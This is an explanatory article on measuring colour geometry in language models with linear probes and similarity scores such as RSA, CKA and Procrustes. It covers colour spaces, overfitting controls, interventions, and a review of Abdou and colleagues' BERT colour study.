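# Recovering colour geometry from language models with linear probes, and what arithmetic training does to it

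## Colour spaces, model activations and linear probes

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. It represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers, and related words often have nearby vectors. A model's colour geometry is the arrangement of its vectors for colour words, including how far apart they are and whether they form a colour wheel or some other map of colour. If a model learns only from text, any such pattern must come from how people write about colour.

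Colour suits this kind of study because colour scientists have built spaces in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look, so researchers can compare a model's arrangement of colours with a measured one. They usually do this with a linear probe, a simple formula that turns a model's vector into colour coordinates. How much a successful probe means depends on where in the model the vector comes from and which coordinates the probe predicts.

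### A colour word inside a model

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) studies colour words in BERT and similar models, using template sentences such as "the skirt is red". A program called a tokenizer first cuts each sentence into tokens, the units in the model's fixed vocabulary. A common word like "red" is normally a single token. If a rarer word like "turquoise" is split into several tokens, Abdou and colleagues average their vectors to get one vector for the word.

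Each token in the model's vocabulary has its own row in a table of numbers, and that row is the token's embedding. In the large version of BERT, a row holds 1,024 numbers. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them. The embedding of "red" is the same in "the skirt is red" as in "red tape", because the model looks it up before taking the surrounding words into account.

A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, then sends the vectors through a stack of layers. The models in Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, have between 26 and 42. A layer has two working parts. Attention gathers information from other positions in the sentence, and a feed-forward network processes each position by itself. Leaving out some rescaling that varies from model to model, the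 layer adds both results to the vector that was already there:

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + feed-forward(l)

Here h(0) is the embedding and l counts the layers. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. By the middle layers, the activation at "red" is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far, which may include the information that the red thing is a skirt. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into its prediction, which is a score for every token on its list.

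BERT can attend to words both before and after a given word, but models that produce text from left to right, such as Llama and Mistral, cannot attend to later words. Given "the red skirt is there", such a model computes its activation at "red" without any information about the skirt.

Researchers can read the vector off at any layer. Loyola and colleagues count the embeddings as layer 0, record the activations at every layer above it, and average over the tokens of a description such as "dark green". Researchers use the word "embedding" loosely, and Abdou and colleagues apply it to a vector from any layer. Reserving the word for layer 0 is useful because an embedding there can hold only information that is the same in every sentence containing the word, while an activation from a later layer can also hold information from the rest of the sentence.

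### The RGB cube, the hue circle and CIELAB

Screens make colours by mixing red, green and blue light, and the RGB cube uses the amounts of the three as a colour's coordinates. *A Standard Default Color Space for the Internet* (Stokes, Anderson and colleagues, 1996) proposed sRGB, the version now in general use, with codes from 0 to 255 for each channel. Black is (0, 0, 0), white is (255, 255, 255), pure red is (255, 0, 0) and yellow, a mix of red and green light, is (255, 255, 0). Before sRGB, the same three numbers could give different colours on different devices, but sRGB defines the colours they should produce on a reference display. The light a channel produces rises roughly as the code to the power of 2.2, so a code of 128, halfway up the scale, produces only about 22 percent of the full light.

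The hue circle follows the edges of the RGB cube that don't touch black or white, from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red. Drawing programs usually place these six colours 60 degrees apart. Pink, brick and scarlet can have the same hue angle but differ in lightness and strength.

CIELAB is an attempt to replace screen coordinates with perceptual ones. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) introduced it in 1976, and ISO/CIE's *Colorimetry* (2019) gives the current definition. It starts from three quantities X, Y and Z, which summarise how a standard human observer responds to a light, and divides each by its value for a reference white (Xn, Yn, Zn). Then:

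L = 116 f(Y/Yn) − 16

a = 500 [f(X/Xn) − f(Y/Yn)]

b = 200 [f(Y/Yn) − f(Z/Zn)]

The function f is a cube root, except very near black, where it is linear. The cube root reflects how a little extra light is easier to see on a dark patch than on a bright one. L runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, a runs from green to red, and b runs from blue to yellow. Hue is still an angle, now measured around the grey axis, but the spacing is different. Cyan and blue are now about 110 degrees apart, while blue and magenta are about 22 degrees apart. A model could therefore have the hues in the right order round a circle and still match the spacing of one version much better than the other.

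The difference between two colours, Delta E, is in its simplest form the straight-line distance between their CIELAB points:

Delta E = √[(difference in L)² + (difference in a)² + (difference in b)²]

A Delta E of about 2.3 is a just-noticeable difference under controlled viewing, and Loyola and colleagues use this figure to interpret their reference distances. The documentation of Colour, a colour science software library, gives a rough scale for Delta E: below 1 an observer notices no difference, between 2 and 3.5 an untrained observer begins to notice one, and above 5 the observer sees two different colours.

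ISO/CIE describes the space as "approximately uniform", and CIELAB distances are known to be inaccurate for blues. Later formulas, such as CMC and CIEDE2000, keep the CIELAB coordinates but weight the differences to better match what people report. Abdou and colleagues use the CMC formula to compare distances, whereas the threshold of 2.3 applies to straight-line distance in CIELAB. Two papers that report "Delta E" may therefore be using different formulas.

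### Why the RGB cube is not a map of perception

Pure red and pure yellow differ only in the green channel, so raising green from 0 to 255 leads from one to the other along an edge of the RGB cube. The table divides this edge into five steps of 51, which are equally long in RGB, and gives their lengths in CIELAB, calculated with the standard conversion formulas. It also gives the CIELAB lengths of five equal RGB steps from black to white.

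| Change in code | Delta E, red to yellow (green channel only) | Delta E, black to white (all three channels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 51 | 8 | 21 |
| 51 to 102 | 19 | 22 |
| 102 to 153 | 27 | 20 |
| 153 to 204 | 30 | 19 |
| 204 to 255 | 30 | 18 |

The last step towards yellow is about four times as large as the first step away from red. Straight-line distance is a crude measure of differences this large, but the more elaborate CIEDE2000 formula gives about the same ratio, with smaller figures of about 4 for the first step and 15 for the last. Steps between greys are much more even. Stokes and colleagues describe the curved code scale as nearly uniform to the eye, which seems fair when only lightness changes, but the steps become uneven when hue changes.

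If a model's colour vectors form a perfect RGB cube, the distances between them match differences in screen codes. The first and last steps from red to yellow would be the same length, although people do not perceive them as equal. Recovering the cube therefore shows something about the model, but leaves open whether its geometry is perceptual.

### What a linear probe is

A linear probe is a formula with adjustable numbers:

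predicted coordinates = W × vector + b

The vector comes from the model, W is a table of weights with one row per coordinate, and b is a constant shift (unrelated to the b axis of CIELAB). Fitting a probe means choosing W and b to make the predictions as close as possible to the known coordinates of a set of colours. Fitting does not change the model.

With a vector of 1,024 numbers and three coordinates to predict, W holds 3,072 weights. A study may have only a few hundred colours, or a few dozen. With so many weights and so few colours, a probe can usually reproduce the coordinates of the colours used to fit it exactly, even if somebody has shuffled them. Abdou and colleagues therefore charge the probe for its weights. They minimise

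‖XW − Y‖² + α‖W‖₁

where X stacks the model's vectors, one colour per row, and Y stacks the CIELAB coordinates. The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is the total absolute size of the weights multiplied by a price α, and a higher price drives more of the weights to zero. Colours left out of the fit, together with control tasks, then supply the score.

The probe is limited to a linear formula because a more flexible one could compute colour coordinates that the model never had in any convenient form. A linear probe can rotate, stretch, skew and shift the cloud of vectors and discard dimensions, but it cannot bend the cloud, so it preserves straight lines and midpoints.

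That property separates the two colour spaces. The midpoint of red and yellow in RGB is an orange with a green code of about 128. Their midpoint in CIELAB is a lighter, yellower orange with a green code somewhat above 153. Suppose a model's vectors formed an exact RGB cube and held nothing else about colour. A linear probe that placed red and yellow correctly in CIELAB would then put the RGB midpoint where the CIELAB midpoint belongs. Vectors with many dimensions can avoid this error by holding the RGB coordinates in some directions and the CIELAB coordinates in others, and separate probes could then recover each space exactly. The two spaces are also similar enough (white is light in both, and red is far from green) that a model holding one of them should score fairly well against the other. A good score against CIELAB is therefore weaker evidence of perceptual structure than it looks, unless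 the same study also tests RGB.

### Decodable, distance-preserving, used

Saying that a model "has" a colour space can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that colour is decodable, meaning that some linear probe predicts the coordinates of colours it was not fitted on. Because the probe may stretch and skew the space, we can infer little from this about distances in the model. Suppose a model encoded the contrast between red and green as a shift of 100 units and the contrast between light and dark as a shift of 1. A probe would rescale both axes and recover the colour space without error, although pale pink and dark maroon would be near neighbours in the model's own vectors. The probe also ignores directions that don't help it predict colour. Two words can match in the three directions that encode colour but lie far apart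 in the remaining thousand because they differ in grammar or frequency.

The geometry is distance-preserving if the distances between the model's vectors for colour words roughly match the distances between those colours in CIELAB, before any mapping is fitted. A researcher tests this by computing the distance or similarity between every pair of colour words in the model, doing the same in CIELAB, and comparing the two lists. Abdou and colleagues run this test separately from the linear mapping. Loyola and colleagues base their measure of perceptual alignment on pairwise similarity, and they say explicitly that it concerns which colours are close to which, not exact distances. If all distances matched perfectly, up to an overall scale, a linear probe would have to succeed, but a probe can also succeed when the distances match poorly.

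The third claim is that later layers use the colour structure and that the model's output depends on it. Even an accurate probe cannot establish this, because the researcher adds the probe and the model never runs it. An activation may carry colour information that comes from which words appear together in text, without any later layer using it. Testing for use requires an intervention, in which the researcher alters the activation along the direction the probe found, lets the model finish its computation, and checks whether its answer changes as the altered colour would predict. Loyola and colleagues include what they call functional validation, in which they fit further linear probes to colour tasks such as classification. These probes also show only that the information can be decoded, though for more practical tasks.

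### Three meanings of "trained on arithmetic"

The phrase "trained on arithmetic" covers three different experiments in this area, and results from one do not carry over to the others.

In the first, a small transformer starts from random weights and learns to complete colour equations such as "red + blue = purple", in which every colour is an arbitrary symbol. The experimenter works out the answers from colour coordinates that the model never receives. An ordinary language model's token embeddings can already encode semantic and numeric structure before a task begins, as Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Context Algebra*. This model starts without that structure, so the equations are its only source of information, and the experiment tests whether they are enough for it to reconstruct the hidden coordinates. Whatever it reconstructs will reflect the rule used to compute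 the answers. If that rule mixes RGB values, the natural structure to look for is an RGB cube, and finding one would not be evidence about human vision.

In the second, the equations involve only numbers, not colours. The standard case is modular addition, where sums wrap round like hours on a clock, so 7 + 8 = 3 when the wrap is at 12. Ordinary addition also belongs here. The question is what shape the vectors for numbers form when a model learns to add. Wrapping suggests a circle, so a circular probe is suitable. It maps a vector linearly to a plane and reads the angle as the answer. In a plot, the resulting circle may look just like a hue circle, but it represents numbers, and a model of this kind has no colour words to probe.

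The third takes a language model that already has vectors for colour words and trains it further on arithmetic, to find out whether the colour geometry present at the start survives, weakens or changes shape. This requires measuring the geometry before and after the extra training, preferably with one probe fitted before it and another fitted afterwards. If the first probe fails after training, the colour information may be gone, or the training may only have rotated the vectors, in which case the new probe would do as well as the first one did originally.

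## How recovery of a geometry is measured

Researchers use two kinds of score to compare a model with a colour space or with its own earlier state. A probe score measures whether colour can be decoded from the model's vectors, and a similarity score measures whether the model preserves the distances between colours. Both scores can be high for vectors unrelated to colour if researchers compute them carelessly.

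### Fitting and scoring a ridge probe

Take a grid of 216 colours, with six levels each of red, green and blue (0, 51, 102, 153, 204 and 255), and suppose a researcher has one vector from the model for each colour. She first sets some colours aside for testing. The vectors of the remaining n colours become the rows of a table X, and their RGB codes the rows of a table Y. She subtracts each column's average from it, which takes care of the probe's constant shift. A ridge probe is the table of weights W that minimises

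(1/n)‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares of all the entries. Ridge charges for the squares of the weights, not for their absolute sizes as Abdou and colleagues do, so it shrinks all the weights and seldom removes one. It also has a direct solution, which Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, write out for a single coordinate. For all three together it is

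W = (C + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY/n, with C = XᵀX/n

Here C is the covariance matrix of the vectors' dimensions, and I is the identity matrix. Along a principal direction with variance s, the penalty multiplies the weight by s/(s + λ). If s is far larger than λ, the weight barely changes, and if s equals λ, it halves. Ridge therefore favours information in the directions where the vectors vary most. If a model held colour perfectly but only in directions with very low variance, a heavy penalty would hide it.

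To choose λ, the researcher sets aside part of the fitting set, fits the probe to the rest with several values of λ, and keeps the value that does best on the part set aside. She then refits the probe on the whole fitting set. If she chooses λ by its performance on the test colours instead, the test score comes out too high. The same happens if she uses the test colours to choose the best of 40 layers.

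The probe then predicts coordinates ŷ for the test colours, and the usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²

where y is a colour's true position and ȳ is the average position. A perfect probe scores 1. Always guessing the average colour scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that scores below 0, despite the square in the name. On this grid an R² of 0.9 still leaves a typical error of about 28 codes per channel, just over half a step.

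With few colours, researchers often leave out one at a time. For 216 colours, they fit 216 probes, each on 215 colours, and use each probe to predict the missing colour. They have to leave out every sentence about that colour, not just one. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, put 188 stars, constellations and other objects into 25 prompts each and fitted probes to predict their positions in the sky. When they tested an object, they left all 25 of its prompts out of the fit. If some had stayed in, the probe could have returned a position it had memorised for that name.

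### A probe on vectors that know nothing of colour

Suppose now that the 216 vectors have 64 dimensions filled with random, normally distributed numbers. A probe with no penalty, scored on the colours it was fitted to, still reaches an R² of about

64/215 = 0.30

After centring, the 216 red values form a single point in a 215-dimensional space. The probe can exactly match any point in the 64-dimensional subspace that the random columns span. Projecting an unrelated point onto this subspace keeps, on average, 64/215 of its squared length.

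The same vectors score about −0.44 when each colour is left out in turn and predicted by a probe fitted to the others. The probe has fitted its weights to coincidences, so its predictions for a new colour are worse than guessing the average. A well-chosen ridge penalty shrinks those weights towards zero and raises the score to about 0, which is the correct result.

When the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are colours, the slice normally fills the whole space, so a probe can fit even shuffled coordinates exactly. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. If a similarity score doesn't change under any invertible linear transformation of the vectors, it gives the same result for all full-rank sets of vectors with as many dimensions as items.

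Berdnikov and Liokumovich limit overfitting by giving the probe only the first 4 or 8 principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. With 8 components and 188 objects, chance alone would produce an in-sample R² of only about 0.04. Their leave-one-out scores reach 0.65 to 0.85 in the better models, so overfitting can't explain them.

### Leaving out one colour, or a whole face

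Leave-one-out removes the overfitting but can still be an easy test, because nearly every colour on the 216-colour grid sits between close neighbours that stay in the fit. A rule that predicts each missing colour as the average of the colours one step away, using no global map of colour, scores an R² of 0.993 over the whole grid. Its predictions are exact for colours inside the cube and slightly wrong for those on its surface.

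A linear probe can imitate the rule if the vectors have many dimensions and neighbouring colours overlap in some of them. For example, if each dimension of a model responded to one small patch of colour space, the vectors would encode which colours resemble each other locally, but no direction would correspond to "more red". Leave-one-out evaluation would barely distinguish this model from one with a true red axis.

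Leaving out a whole face of the cube distinguishes a linear probe from the neighbour rule. Suppose the researcher removes all 36 colours with a red code of 255 and fits on the other 180. The neighbour rule predicts a red code of 204 for every removed colour, because that is the highest red code left. If the model's vectors are an exact linear image of the RGB cube, the probe extrapolates one step along the red axis and predicts 255. In that ideal case, four colours that don't lie in one plane would be enough to fix the whole map. Leaving out a larger block, such as half the cube or all the blues, requires the probe to extrapolate further.

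R² is undefined for red because every colour on the held-out face has the same red code, so the average error in codes is a better measure. Ridge also pulls predictions towards the middle, so a probe may fall short of 255 even when the model's red axis is straight. The researcher can check this by removing 36 colours at random instead and comparing the errors, since the probe then trains on the same number of colours but doesn't have to extrapolate.

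The sky study leaves out only individual objects. When the star Betelgeuse is missing, its constellation Orion, the star Rigel and the Orion Nebula all remain, so the probe could place Betelgeuse from its neighbours. The best median errors, 12 to 21 degrees, are about the size of a constellation, whose typical radius is 10 to 15 degrees. Still, a probe with four or eight inputs has too few weights to memorise the positions of 188 objects, so the broad arrangement must be present in those components. The problem is worse for probes that use a thousand dimensions at once.

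### RSA, CKA and Procrustes

Similarity scores avoid the fitted weights. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the pairwise distances in the model with those in the colour space, 23,220 of each for 216 colours:

RSA = correlation of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ with ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖, over all pairs i < j

Neuroscientists use RSA to compare brains with models because, as *Representational geometry* explains, it doesn't require matching the units of one system to those of the other. The correlation is often Spearman's, which uses only the rank order of the distances. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) uses RSA with cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors measured at the origin. Shifting all the vectors by the same amount changes these angles but not the straight-line distances between them, so RSA can give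 different results with the two measures.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of similarities. In its linear form, with the columns of X and Y centred, it is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

and runs from 0 to 1. Loyola and colleagues use another version, in which similarity falls off along a bell curve as distance grows, and they set the width of the curve from the median distance. Their scores therefore depend on that choice of width as well as on the model.

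Harvey and colleagues show that linear CKA can be interpreted in terms of probes. If we assign each colour an arbitrary number, we can fit two linear readouts of those numbers, one from the model and one from the colour coordinates, with a penalty on large weights. Averaging the agreement between the two readouts over all possible assignments, then normalising, gives linear CKA. CKA therefore takes every possible target into account, rather than only the three that a colour probe predicts.

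Procrustes alignment turns one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other. The researcher centres both tables and scales each to a total size of 1, then pads the colour table with zero columns until it is as wide as the model's. The best rotation R minimises ‖XR − Y‖², and it comes from the singular value decomposition of XᵀY, a standard factorisation into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation:

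XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, R = UVᵀ, similarity = sum of the entries of Σ

*Geometric Stability* (2026) uses this form, in which 1 is a perfect match. Singh and Chopra first reduce the model's distances and the human distances to two-dimensional maps and then align the maps, so their score does not reflect anything lost in the reduction.

The table lists which changes to the model's vectors leave each score unchanged. A mirror image counts as a match under all of these scores, because the permitted rotations include reflections.

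| Score | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible affine map |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of a probe with no penalty (more colours than dimensions) | unaffected | unaffected | unaffected |
| R² of a ridge probe | unaffected | unaffected if λ scales too | affected |
| RSA with straight-line distances | unaffected | unaffected | affected |
| Linear CKA | unaffected | unaffected | affected |
| Procrustes | unaffected | unaffected if both tables first get size 1 | affected |

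The condition on Procrustes matters when comparing papers, since *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, also lists a variant that skips the scaling.

Researchers disagree about whether a score should stay the same under affine maps, the property in the last column. One argument that it should is that the next layer of a network begins by multiplying the vectors by its own weights. If somebody stretched the vectors and changed those weights to compensate, the network's output would stay the same, so it seems odd for a similarity score to change. Kornblith and colleagues reply that scale matters during training, and that networks trained from different random starts agree on which directions are large. For colour, the choice depends on the claim being made, because stretching the vectors leaves colour decodable but can change which colours are close together.

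### How both results can be true

Suppose a model's vectors have 64 independent, normally distributed dimensions of equal variance. Three of them are the colour coordinates and 61 have nothing to do with colour. A probe recovers colour perfectly by reading the three. The squared distance between two vectors, however, is a sum of 64 equally variable terms, and only three of them also appear in the squared colour distance. The correlation between the two is

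3/√(3 × 64) = √(3/64) ≈ 0.22

With many colours, linear CKA and Procrustes similarity are both 0.22. One paper may therefore report near-perfect decoding and another weak alignment, and both may accurately describe the same model.

The result depends on how much of the vector's variance comes from colour. The next table shows the same calculation when each colour coordinate has 0.1, 1 or 10 times the variance of each unrelated coordinate.

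| Relative variance of colour | Probe R² | RSA (squared distances) and linear CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.57 |

In the bottom row, the unrelated dimensions still hold two thirds of the total variance but barely affect CKA. CKA and RSA on squared distances weight each direction by the square of its variance, so a few large directions can dominate. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows formally that unequal scaling and redundant features can lower raw CKA even when two systems share all the structure that matters to their task.

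A similarity measure can also err the other way, by missing damage that a probe detects. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, smallest first. They had to delete 97 percent of the components before the CKA distance between the damaged layer and the original exceeded the distance between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. By then the accuracy of a probe for positive or negative sentiment had fallen from 80 to 63 percent, where guessing gives 50. Procrustes distance detected the damage earlier, at about 85 percent of components, when accuracy was 70 percent. Harvey and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this. A small Procrustes distance guarantees that linear readouts agree closely on average, but the converse doesn't hold. Loyola and colleagues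 point out that Ding and colleagues compare networks with each other, so the finding may not fully carry over to comparisons with a fixed reference such as CIELAB.

CKA also has an overfitting problem. Between random 1,024-dimensional vectors and unrelated colour coordinates, linear CKA averages about 0.11 with 216 colours and about 0.34 with 27, so scores from sets of different sizes are hard to compare. To address this, Loyola and colleagues cut a set of more than 4,000 English colour descriptions to 122, the size of their smallest set, and measured again.

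### Shuffled labels, control tasks and baselines

The simplest control is to shuffle the colours' coordinates, so that "red" might get the position of teal, and then repeat the entire procedure, including the choice of λ. After several hundred shuffles, the researcher can count how often a shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. In the 64-dimensional example, the shuffled in-sample scores would be around 0.30, so a real score of 0.33 would not be evidence of colour geometry. If shuffled labels score well above 0 on held-out colours, information has leaked between the fit and the test.

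Loyola and colleagues checked CKA on inputs with known expected results. Shuffled and random inputs gave alignment near zero, and the CIELAB coordinates, used in place of a model's vectors, gave high alignment. The check with CIELAB coordinates is useful when the main finding is a low score, because a fault in the code could also cause a low score.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a control for probes that see the same words in fitting and in testing. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. In the control task every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence. The only way to succeed is to memorise each word's tag. They define

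selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On vectors from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real tags and 71.2 percent on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the control shows that the one with the hidden layer could have memorised nearly everything.

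Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), probably because words are easier to identify from the first layer. Colour studies that compare layers face the same risk if the test set repeats words from the fitting set. If they hold out colour words, a probe can't learn random assignments for words it never saw, so the control score drops to chance.

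Critics doubt that the control measures what it should. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that pure memorisation is the best way to solve a control task, which makes the task a poor imitation of a language task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the prompting method reached 74 percent on randomly assigned tags, so selectivity ranked it the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper explains that a control score is not due to the probe alone, since the vectors themselves contain the identity of each word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still takes high selectivity to mean that the vectors "genuinely" encode the property. That seems too strong, because high selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation but the probe may still be reading something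 that only correlates with the property.

More recent work designs the control to test for a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will correct a wrong direct answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper therefore shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

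A colour study could do the same by shuffling coordinates within each broad colour category, such as the blues or the greens. A probe that beats this control distinguishes shades within a category, such as navy and sky blue, rather than only sorting words into categories.

Other baselines replace the model and keep the real coordinates. An untrained network with the same design and random weights shows how much the probe gets from the input alone. The probe can recover some colour structure even here, because "dark green" and "light green" share a token and so get similar vectors before any training. Singh and Chopra give the model colours as codes such as #9B081A, which directly spell out the red, green and blue values, so the baseline in that case is the characters of the code. Simple word vectors, built by counting which words occur near each other, are a stronger baseline. If the probe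 recovers colour from them as well as it does from the transformer, the transformer's layers have added nothing that the probe can detect.

A rival geometry can also serve as a baseline. Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested whether their models encoded a sphere or a flat star chart, two maps with highly correlated coordinates. They modelled squared distances in the activations as a weighted sum of the squared differences along each axis of both maps, since squared distances add across independent coordinates. The weight was zero or negative for the axis found only in the flat chart, a longitude with a break where 360 degrees meets 0. Another coordinate was nearly the same in both maps, so its weight could not be divided between them. A study of colour could compare the axes of the RGB cube and CIELAB in the same way, but would have the same difficulty with lightness.

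### What a linear probe misses

A low probe score shows that the model has no linear code for the target, but it may still have a nonlinear one. An example is chroma, the strength of a colour, which in CIELAB is the distance from the grey axis, √(a² + b²). Vivid red and vivid green lie on opposite sides of grey and have similar chroma, so no single direction runs from dull to vivid. If a model represented only the CIELAB coordinates, did so perfectly, and had colours spread evenly around grey, a linear probe for chroma would score about 0. The model would still encode chroma as distance from grey, and a probe that squared a and b first would recover it.

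Hue is an angle, so its value in degrees jumps from 359 back to 0 at red. Suppose the vectors place hues evenly around a perfect circle. A linear probe that predicts hue in degrees can then reach an R² of at most 6/π², about 0.61, with the largest errors near red, where the target jumps but the vectors hardly change. If the probe instead predicts the sine and cosine of the hue, converting them to an angle gives a perfect score from the same vectors.

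More flexible probes would catch both cases, but Hewitt and Liang give the standard objection that if the vectors preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. A good score then reflects the probe's own computation. Supporters of flexible probes can reply that researchers can control and test a probe's capacity. Cutting the hidden layer of Hewitt and Liang's one-layer probe from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Testing on held-out words also prevents a probe from gaining by memorisation. The extra flexibility often makes little difference anyway. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies small models trained on tasks such as matching brackets, a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.969 where a linear one scored 0.961. Where the linear probe did badly, scoring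 0.560, the probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525.

The reply works for testing whether information is present. It is weaker for geometry, because a flexible probe could map an RGB cube exactly onto CIELAB coordinates, and we could not tell from its score which of the two shapes the model has. A compromise is to choose the curved form in advance, such as a sine and cosine or a sum of squares, and compare its score with the linear probe's on the same held-out colours.

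### What an intervention adds

Linear decodability can reasonably be treated as a hint that a model uses a geometry, though the two can be only loosely related. Later layers start with linear operations on the same vectors, so they can access anything a linear probe can read. But in the sky study, the models that reason before answering place most stars to within 1 degree when asked directly for coordinates, while the probes are accurate only to 12 to 21 degrees. In one of these models, gpt-oss-120b, the probe finds little, yet the model places over 70 percent of the objects within 1 degree. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what the models use the sphere for, if anything.

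Only an intervention can test for use. To move the colour that a probe reads by an amount δ, say from red towards blue, the smallest sufficient change to the activation is

Δh = δ(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ

If later layers use the direction, the model should now answer questions about the object as if it were bluer. The researcher also tries random changes of the same length, since a large enough change in any direction can disturb the output. If only the colour change has the predicted effect, later layers can use that direction. The smallest change may still produce an activation unlike any that occurs in practice, so a good second test is to swap in the activation from a sentence about something blue.

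Deleting the probe's directions tests whether the model needs them, but a null result is hard to interpret. A model might hold two copies of colour, one noisier than the other. If the probe relies mostly on the cleaner copy, deleting its directions leaves the noisier one for later layers to use. Performance might then barely drop, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model did not use colour. A sensible precaution, named in the title of *Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test*, is to fit a new probe after the deletion and check whether it still finds colour.

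## Colour words in BERT and the CIELAB space

Much of the later research on colour in language models builds on a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, which compared BERT and two similar models with CIELAB. The distances between colour words agreed only modestly with CIELAB, while a linear mapping scored about 0.75. The distance result is probably more informative, because the mapping uses only 18 colour words.

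### From 330 chips to 18 words

The colours are the 330 chips of the Munsell chart, a set of colour samples often used to study colour naming. For an earlier dataset, the Color Lexicon of American English, 51 people gave each chip a one-word name of their own choosing, using 122 words in all. Abdou and colleagues kept the 18 words that people had used at least 100 times: red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, pink, brown, black, white, gray, maroon, peach, olive, turquoise, violet, lavender and aqua. Each word's point in CIELAB is the average position of the chips that people had given that name.

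Abdou and colleagues obtained vectors for the colour words in three ways. They gave the model each word alone, in sentences sampled at random from Common Crawl (a large collection of web pages), and in three templates: "the skirt is red", "i have a red skirt" and "the red skirt is there". The templates used 122 objects that could plausibly have many colours, from 13 categories such as clothing and appliances. This gave 366 sentences for each of the 18 colour words, or 6,588 in total. The template sentences were identical apart from the colour word, so differences between the vectors for "red" and "blue" could not come from the surrounding words.

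The three models were the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. BERT and RoBERTa learn by predicting hidden words, and ELECTRA learns by detecting words that another network has swapped in. For comparison, Abdou and colleagues used fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, and co-occurrence vectors, which list how strongly a colour word is associated with each word found within one, two or three positions of it.

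### Two tests and their scores

The distance comparison is a form of RSA over the 153 pairs that 18 words make. In the model, the similarity of two words is the correlation between their vectors. In CIELAB it is

similarity = exp(−0.001 × distance²)

which falls to 0.08 at a distance of 50, so that very different colours all count as about equally different. The score is Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. Since τ depends only on the order of the similarities, the shape of this curve makes no difference to the result. A τ of 0.24 means that the model and CIELAB agree on which of two similarities is larger about 62 percent of the time, where chance gives 50.

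A penalised linear probe predicts each colour chip's CIELAB coordinates from a weighted average of the vectors for the words people used to name it. If 30 people called a chip blue and 21 called it purple, the average is 30/51 of the "blue" vector plus 21/51 of the "purple" vector. Abdou and colleagues fitted the probe to five sixths of the chips, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every chip had been in a test set. As a control, they shuffled the coordinates among the chips ten times. The probe's score, called selectivity, is the variance explained with the real coordinates minus the variance explained with the shuffled ones.

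| Vectors | Distance comparison (τ), best layer | Average over layers | Linear mapping, best layer | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word alone | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| BERT, random sentences | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| BERT, templates | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa, word alone | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| RoBERTa, random sentences | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
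| RoBERTa, templates | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA, word alone | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| ELECTRA, random sentences | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| ELECTRA, templates | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| fastText | 0.23 | – | 0.72 | – |
| Co-occurrence, 1 to 3 words | 0.11 to 0.17 | – | 0.70 to 0.72 | – |

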